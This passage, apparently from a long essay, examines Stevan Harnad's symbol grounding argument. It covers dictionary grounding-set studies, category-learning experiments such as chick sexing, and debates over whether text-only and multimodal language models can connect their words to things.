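|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 (9%) | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 (8%) | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 (12%) | about 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 (12%) | about 1,396 |

In all four dictionaries, the minimal set is roughly 1.5% of the words or a little less. Each dictionary has a huge number of these sets, so no particular list of words is special. Harnad still relied on these results in *Language Writ Large* (2024).

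The numbers depend on simplifications. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues used only the first meaning of each word, ignored grammar and word order, and counted a word as learned once the reader knew every content word in its definition. In the six-word dictionary, someone who knows "food" would count as having learned "eat", although "what one does with food" also fits cooking. Counting this way understates how many words a real reader would need. But Blondin Massé and colleagues note that people can often understand a definition without knowing every word in it, which would make the real number smaller. The safest conclusion is that a reader needs some words from outside the dictionary but may need surprisingly few.

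### What the kernel words are like

The calculation does not show how people learn the words they start with. Harnad thinks people learn these words by induction, through the senses and through action. If so, kernel words should be more concrete than other words, and people should learn them younger. In the handbook chapter, he reports that both predictions held in a comparison with psychologists' ratings.

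The later study found a more complicated pattern. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues divided the kernel into a core, whose words are defined only by one another, and smaller groups around it called satellites. (In the six-word dictionary, "good" and "bad" would be the core, and "eat" and "food" a satellite, because "food" depends on "good".) People learn core words earliest and use them most, then satellite words, then the rest of the dictionary. This fits Harnad's expectation, but core words are about as concrete as words outside the kernel, and only satellite words are more concrete. Within the satellites, the words furthest from the core are the most concrete but also the rarest and the last learned, which Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues call a puzzle. The pattern also seems inconsistent with the 2013 abstract, which describes a core of "more concrete words".

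None of the differences is large, and those for age and concreteness shrink considerably once the researchers allow for how common the words are. They argue against treating frequency as the real cause, because something must make common words common in the first place. But dictionary writers try to define hard words with easy ones, and easy words are mostly common words that people learn young. The publishers of the Longman and Cambridge dictionaries promised to use a defining vocabulary of about 2,000 familiar words, although the researchers found that they did not always keep to it. The kernel might therefore reflect good editing more than the way people learned to speak. The finding that kernel words are learned early is consistent with Harnad's theory, but we would probably see much the same pattern if the theory were false.

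Harnad and his colleagues warn against reading a dictionary as a record of how a person learned to speak. They consider it "almost certainly false" that anyone learns one minimal set of words through the senses and everything else from definitions. A child who learns "dog" from seeing dogs continues to meet dogs after hearing them described, and direct experience and explanation complement each other throughout life. The researchers insist only that the first few words cannot come from definitions.

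A published dictionary is also the work of many people, so it does not show how any one of them stores words. To get closer to how one person does, the team made an online game in which a player defines a word, then the words in its definition, and so on until every word has a definition. The resulting dictionaries have about 200 words, with a minimal grounding set of about 33. Around nine-tenths of the words are in the kernel, compared with a tenth in a published dictionary. This is to be expected, because the game adds a word only when a player needs it to define another.

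### Brain recordings and changes in perception

In *Acquiring the Mental Lexicon Through Sensorimotor Category Learning*, St-Louis, Corbeil and colleagues (2008) investigated whether people who learn a category from a description end up with the same thing as people who learn it from experience. Foragers and dictionaries can't answer this question. The researchers used event-related potentials, which are brief waves of electrical brain activity recorded at the scalp. Participants first tried to learn a category by trial and error. In those who succeeded, a late positive part of the wave grew stronger, starting with the trials in which they had worked out the rule and could put it into words. It did not grow stronger in those who failed. Once the experimenters told the unsuccessful learners the rule, they could sort correctly and the same late wave appeared.

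St-Louis and colleagues concluded that the wave reflects people applying a rule in their heads, however they learned it. This seems right, but it suggests only that both kinds of learner do something similar once they know the rule, not that they learned it in a similar way. All the successful learners could state the rule, so they may have been talking themselves through the task. An animal learning by trial and error cannot do that, so these participants are a poor model of learning before language.

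Harnad also thinks that learning a category changes how its members look. In this effect, which he calls categorical perception, two things from the same category become harder to tell apart than two equally different things from different categories. St-Louis, Achim and Harnad looked for a sign of it in brain recordings in *Event-Related Potentials Reflect Categorical Perception Induced by Learning*. Cangelosi and colleagues report that researchers have found the effect in people and in neural networks, and they describe an early network experiment by Harnad, Hanson and Lubin. The networks first learned to reproduce lines of different lengths, which gave a baseline for how differently a network represented any two lines. They then learned to sort the lines into short, middle and long. Afterwards they represented lines from the same category as more alike than before, and lines from different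 categories as less alike. When Harnad and another colleague repeated the experiment, the effect did not appear if the categories were extremely easy or hard to separate.

Those networks learned only by induction. The mushroom simulations give a hint about instruction, because the thieves' networks separated returnable mushrooms more widely from the other kinds than the toilers' networks did. Cangelosi and Harnad take this as a sign that language can change how the world looks. But the thieves were responding to calls, which were the same for all mushrooms of one kind, so the separation may reflect the calls more than how anything looked.

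### Chick-sexing

The best evidence that a few words can replace a lot of practice comes from chick sexing. Hatcheries need to separate male from female chicks within hours of hatching, and the only visible difference is in a bump about the size of a pinhead. Professionals sort around 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed a professional who had sorted 55 million chicks over 50 years. With his help, they worked out a simple rule: the bump is rounded in males and pointed or flat in females.

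They then showed 18 photographs to students and university staff who had never done the job. These novices got 60.5% right, little better than guessing. After spending about a minute on a sheet that explained where to look and what to look for, they got 84%. A second group took the test twice without the sheet and did not improve. Five professionals got only 72% on the same photographs. The instructed novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals, and the correlation between the two groups' scores on individual pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

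This fits Harnad's account well. The novices already had the categories "round", "pointed" and "flat", and the sheet combined them into a new one. The professionals had learned on live birds, with experts checking their work, and none recalled seeing a diagram like the sheet's. But the sheet also had sample drawings, so the instruction was not purely verbal.

Harnad described the result in 2000 as bringing a novice to "90% of grandmaster performance level". The study's figure close to 90% is the novices' estimated accuracy, not their performance relative to experts. The photographs included many rare and difficult types, so Biederman and Shiffrar also estimated how people would score if each type came up as often as it does in a hatchery. The instructed novices would get 89.8% right and the professionals 84.1%. Harnad's description therefore understates the result, because the novices did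 better than the professionals on photographs.

The experiment probably overstates what instruction can achieve with real chicks. Professionals can press on a live bird to see the bump more clearly, and their best accuracy averages 99.4%. They estimated that they needed about two and a half months to reach 95% and several years to learn all the rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar never tested their novices on live birds. Even if the novices had reached 90% on live birds, they would have made one mistake in ten, compared with about one in 170 for a professional at their best. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers a cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each error. At those rates, someone with 90% accuracy would have earned $9 on a thousand chicks and owed $35 in penalties.

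## What the account implies about learning meaning from text alone

The novices who learned to sex chicks from an instruction sheet already knew what "round" and "pointed" meant, from a lifetime of seeing and handling things. On Harnad's account, they could not have learned anything from the sheet otherwise. He applies the same reasoning to language models such as ChatGPT, which learn mainly by predicting the next word across an enormous amount of text. He concludes that a model trained only on text does not understand its words, however well it uses them.

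### From the dictionary to the language model

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad gave two versions of the Chinese dictionary puzzle. In the first, the learner is an adult who already speaks another language. Harnad thinks this task is difficult but might be possible, because people have deciphered ancient languages with little more information by drawing on a first language and their experience of the world. In the second, the learner has no first language and no other source of information, and Harnad thinks the task is impossible. He puts a program that only manipulates symbols in this second position.

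Harnad's 1990 argument was directed at programs that follow explicit rules. He thought neural networks could be part of the solution, because a network could learn from sensory input which features distinguish horses from other things, and so connect the name "horse" to horses. Language models are also neural networks, but those trained only on text get no sensory input. His argument still applies to them because it depends on what a system learns from, not how it computes.

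*Language Writ Large* (2025), which Harnad wrote as a conversation with GPT-4, applies the argument to language models. Definitions help only a learner who already has some words grounded through sensing and acting, and a text-only model has none. Harnad rejects the claim, repeated in GPT-4's replies, that such a model has indirect grounding, because indirect grounding has to start from direct grounding.

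Yet a model trained only on text can still teach. Suppose a hiker asks a chatbot how to recognise a poisonous mushroom and gets an accurate description. The hiker can use it if its words are grounded for the hiker, even if they aren't grounded for the chatbot, just as with a printed field guide. Harnad (2025), in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, adds that a model could teach a robot in the same way, once the robot had enough grounded words of its own. The claim that only the learner needs grounded words is the most secure part of the argument, because books already teach this way. It also implies that a model's success as a teacher is not evidence that it understands the lesson.

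### Grounding and feeling

Harnad also holds that understanding is something one feels, and this claim needs separate support. The claim goes back to the philosopher John Searle, who imagined following by hand the rules of a program that converses in Chinese. Searle would produce the right answers without understanding a word, so understanding must involve more than running the program. Harnad accepts this argument but points out that it would not work for a robot, because Searle could follow the robot's program but would not have its eyes and hands.

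A robot could perhaps connect all its words to things and still feel nothing. In 1990 Harnad wrote that a system with the full range of human abilities would be "as close as we can ever hope to get" to one with subjective meaning, but that there was no guarantee it had any. In a later post, *GPT on Gubelmann on Harnad on Symbol Grounding*, he says he thinks feeling is necessary for meaning and understanding, but that he cannot explain how or why anything feels. Someone who doubts that feeling is necessary can still accept the argument about grounding.

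His most recent reason for denying that models feel is weaker than that argument. In *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, Harnad (2026) bases his confidence on empathy, which also convinces him that people and most animals do feel. But he argues in the same post that humans never evolved protection against a machine that talks like a person, because until now only people could talk. If so, people's intuitions about chatbots may be unreliable in either direction. Harnad admits that empathy is fallible, and recalls that as a child he kept candy wrappers in a drawer because he could not bear to treat them as rubbish. When Claude, one of the two chatbots in the exchange, raised this objection, he was tempted not to contest it, but replied that models get their words from people to whom things do matter. That is a good reason to distrust what a model says about its feelings, but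 it does not show that the model has none.

### Why language models do so well

If none of a model's words are grounded, something else has to explain why it uses them so well. Harnad says the models surprised him and that nobody understands how they do what they do. *Language Writ Large* offers what he calls hunches, most about regularities in what people say and write.

Harnad's most original suggestion goes back to his account of how language began. Gestures lost their resemblance to things when they became names, and the sentence "The cat is on the mat" looks nothing like a cat on a mat. Harnad wonders whether some resemblance returns in the pattern formed by a vast number of propositions, which is too large for any person to see. He gives no worked example, but a table of distances between towns may help. No single number in the table resembles any part of the country, but someone with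 enough of them could draw a map. The map still wouldn't show which way is north or what a town is. Harnad likewise thinks such patterns could guide what a model writes without connecting its words to anything.

Chomsky has suggested that the universal rules of grammar may be limits on what people can think. If he is right, only linguists looking for examples write sentences that break those rules, so a model that learns from human writing will follow them too. Harnad also asks whether categorical perception, which he and others found in networks that learned to sort lines, occurs with categories that a model has learned only from descriptions.

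Nobody has tested these ideas as explanations of what language models can do. Harnad does not say how to measure the resemblance he has in mind, or what result would count against it. He also does not think any of these regularities could give a model grounding, only that they would make its ungrounded output more like what a person would say.

### Passing the test of 1976

Judged by performance alone, current language models pass Steklis and Harnad's 1976 test for a language, because they can translate Plato's *Cratylus* and explain in other words whatever has no direct translation.

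Harnad's argument about Stella, the dog with the recorded words, does not help him here either, because she could not go on to say everything else and a chatbot can. To deny that a chatbot is making statements, Harnad has to say that its sentences have the form of propositions but that their words refer to nothing for the chatbot, and then his whole case depends on grounding.

By December 2025, Harnad had accepted that language models pass the verbal Turing test, in which a machine has to converse so well that nobody can tell it from a person, even over a lifetime. But he says they pass by "cheating", because they rely on a superhuman store of text by people whose words were grounded. *Language Writ Large* had used a milder term, calling the models' words parasitic on those of human authors.

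The charge is fair if the test is meant to show how people are able to talk, since no child reads more than a tiny fraction of that text. It is less convincing as proof that the models' words mean nothing. Crib notes matter in an exam because it is meant to measure something besides the answers. Harnad says the models lack grounding, but some philosophers think text can supply that too.

### Whether text can connect words to things

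Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, make the most careful case for this. They distinguish five things that people call grounding, and argue that Harnad's problem concerns only one, the link between a representation and what it represents. They do not claim that language models understand anything. In a later blog post about the paper, they set two conditions for this link. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and the system must have kept that state, through evolution, learning or training, because the information was useful.

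They argue that language models can meet the first condition because people who live in the world wrote the text. The connection is indirect, as is most people's connection to quarks and ancient cities. For the second condition, they rely on fine-tuning, the further training that makes a chatbot more helpful and accurate. Training that favours true answers about uranium should also favour internal states that carry information about uranium.

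Harnad could reply that people who read about quarks already have thousands of words learned in other ways. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that a model's complete dependence on human writers is a substantial difference. Their second condition also raises a problem when people grade the answers, because training then rewards what the graders believe, and a model can learn their mistakes along with the facts. This is less of a problem when a computer does the grading, for example by running code the model has written. The model then learns from what its code does, which is close to induction but limited to files and programs.

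More tentatively, they suggest that predicting text may sometimes be enough without fine-tuning. Networks similar to language models have learned to predict moves in a board game from lists of moves alone. Researchers found that the networks' internal states encoded the board position and affected the next prediction. This is also the closest thing to evidence for Harnad's conjecture about resemblance, since a list of moves does not look like a board. But ordinary writing about cats and mats doesn't follow a few strict rules the way a board game does.

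The two sides disagree mostly about what grounding requires. Harnad asks whether a system can pick out a cat and do something appropriate with it, while Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether something inside the system represents cats. The second requirement is much easier to meet. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader who commented on the post, pointed out that people also design simple automatic controllers with internal states that guide successful behaviour. Harnad's argument shows that definitions alone cannot teach a learner to recognise a cat, but it shows that a model's word "cat" fails to refer to cats only if one already accepts his definition of grounding.

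Reto Gubelmann rejects the symbol grounding problem in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (2024). He argues that it arises only for certain theories of mind and meaning, which nobody has to accept. If words have meaning because people use them according to shared norms, a model that follows the norms needs no further connection to the world.

Harnad agrees with this for part of language. Bengio had made a similar point to him about mathematics, and *Language Writ Large* accepts that mathematical symbols and function words like "if" work by rules of use. A proof is valid whatever its symbols refer to, so a model's success in mathematics is not evidence against Harnad. He does not accept that words like "cat" work the same way. He objects that Gubelmann is discussing how well a tool works, whereas understanding is a question about human cognition. This objection is not enough, because a theory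 of meaning as use is also a theory about people. Harnad could give a better answer, that the norms for "cat" include calling the right animal a cat when one walks in, so a speaker who cannot do that has learned only part of the word's use.

### Adding cameras and limbs

Harnad presented his argument at Mila, Yoshua Bengio's research institute in Montréal. Harnad says Bengio replied that language models have "another kind" of understanding, and that the methods behind them could be extended to sensing and probably to movement. Harnad sees no evidence for more than one kind of understanding. He also thinks that grounding can only work from the bottom up, with induction before instruction.

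An unnamed colleague proposed, more specifically, giving a chatbot robotic arms and a system that learns from video how objects behave, then having it connect the words of a minimal grounding set to things. It would then have those connections as well as everything it had already learned about how words relate. In *Can ChatGPT Be Grounded Top-Down?*, Harnad answers that the robot would still have to learn the categories those words name from experience. Until it had, the language model would be "as useless as a bible to a baby", and afterwards it would be a reference book. In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, Harnad (2025) dismisses "hybrid" as a weasel word for such a machine, which he compares to a toddler with a dictionary. He had called his own proposal a hybrid in 1990, though he already denied that top-down and bottom-up approaches could meet in the middle.

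Harnad is right that connecting a camera does not automatically ground anything, but he has not shown that the order of learning matters. In his 1990 paper, he tests grounding by what a system can do, including identifying and describing the things its symbols refer to. A robot that could do all this would be grounded by that standard, even if it had started with a language model. Harnad comes close to saying so in *Can Toy Robotic Capacities Make Top-Down Meet Bottom-Up?* (2024). Commenting on a video of a talking robot that used OpenAI's software, he called it an ungrounded toy, but added that it would be grounded if it could do the same kind of thing with anything it could talk about. His claim that this route will fail is therefore a prediction that engineers could prove wrong.

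The condition "anything it can talk about" is also stricter than Harnad's theory needs. People talk about Napoleon and electrons without being able to handle either, and elsewhere he requires only a minimal grounding set. He notes that Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear, grounded enough words through her other senses and movement to learn the rest through language.

The dictionary studies suggest that grounding comes in degrees, because a reader who knows half of a minimal set can usually work out some of the other words. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* (2025) also treats understanding as a matter of degree. It describes text-only models as completely ungrounded and assumes that adding other senses gives them a shallow understanding.

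The dictionary argument assumes that the learner has only words, so it does not cover the many current models that learn from images as well as text. To exclude them, Harnad needs the further claim that seeing and naming are not enough without action. He does claim this, and calls the motor side critical. In 1990, however, he put more weight on the senses. On that account, a network that learned from feedback to name the horses in its sensory input would have connected the word to horses. A model that learns to label photographs does something similar, so by the 1990 standard it may have some grounding for "horse". Harnad can reply that people do more with horses than name them, but he would then be asking for more than he did in 1990.

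Robots that learn by acting are even harder for Harnad to exclude. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from a combination of images, language and records of robots' movements. Some of these systems' internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully. Harnad could still object only that such a system can do too little, or that it learned in the wrong order.

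### What current models can do

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. Some scales had little to do with the body, such as how pleasant a word is. Others measured how strongly people experience something through each sense, or how much they use a hand or a foot in dealing with it. The models' ratings matched people's best on the first kind, less well on the senses and least on movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on the visual scales.

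Harnad would expect this pattern, and it suggests pictures supply something those models had not learned from text. But the study compared ratings and did not test whether the models could recognise or handle anything. A model could learn from text how people rate "hammer" and still be unable to recognise a hammer, so better ratings would not refute him. The models were also of the GPT-4 generation, and newer ones may do better.

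Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, tested action more directly in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026). It gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid for ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. A general-purpose model can therefore often direct a body towards a goal, but the test does not show that the model learned its categories by acting, or that it could cope with real objects outside those tasks. It falls far short of what Harnad asked for in 2024. The result is still some evidence against his prediction that a language model would be useless to a robot that had not yet grounded its words.

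Harnad could still object to a robot with a perfect score. *Language Writ Large* distinguishes between building useful tools and explaining how people think, and a robot that starts with most of what humanity has written would not explain well how a two-year-old learns "cat". Ellie Pavlick disagrees with Harnad about language models in general. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), she argues that they can be plausible models of how humans understand language, despite their lack of grounding. Harnad's distinction is reasonable, because two systems can do the same thing in different ways, but it supports a conclusion only about how people learn words. It doesn't settle whether a robot that reliably fetches the cat when asked knows what "cat" refers to. By Harnad's own behavioural test, that would depend on what else the robot could do.
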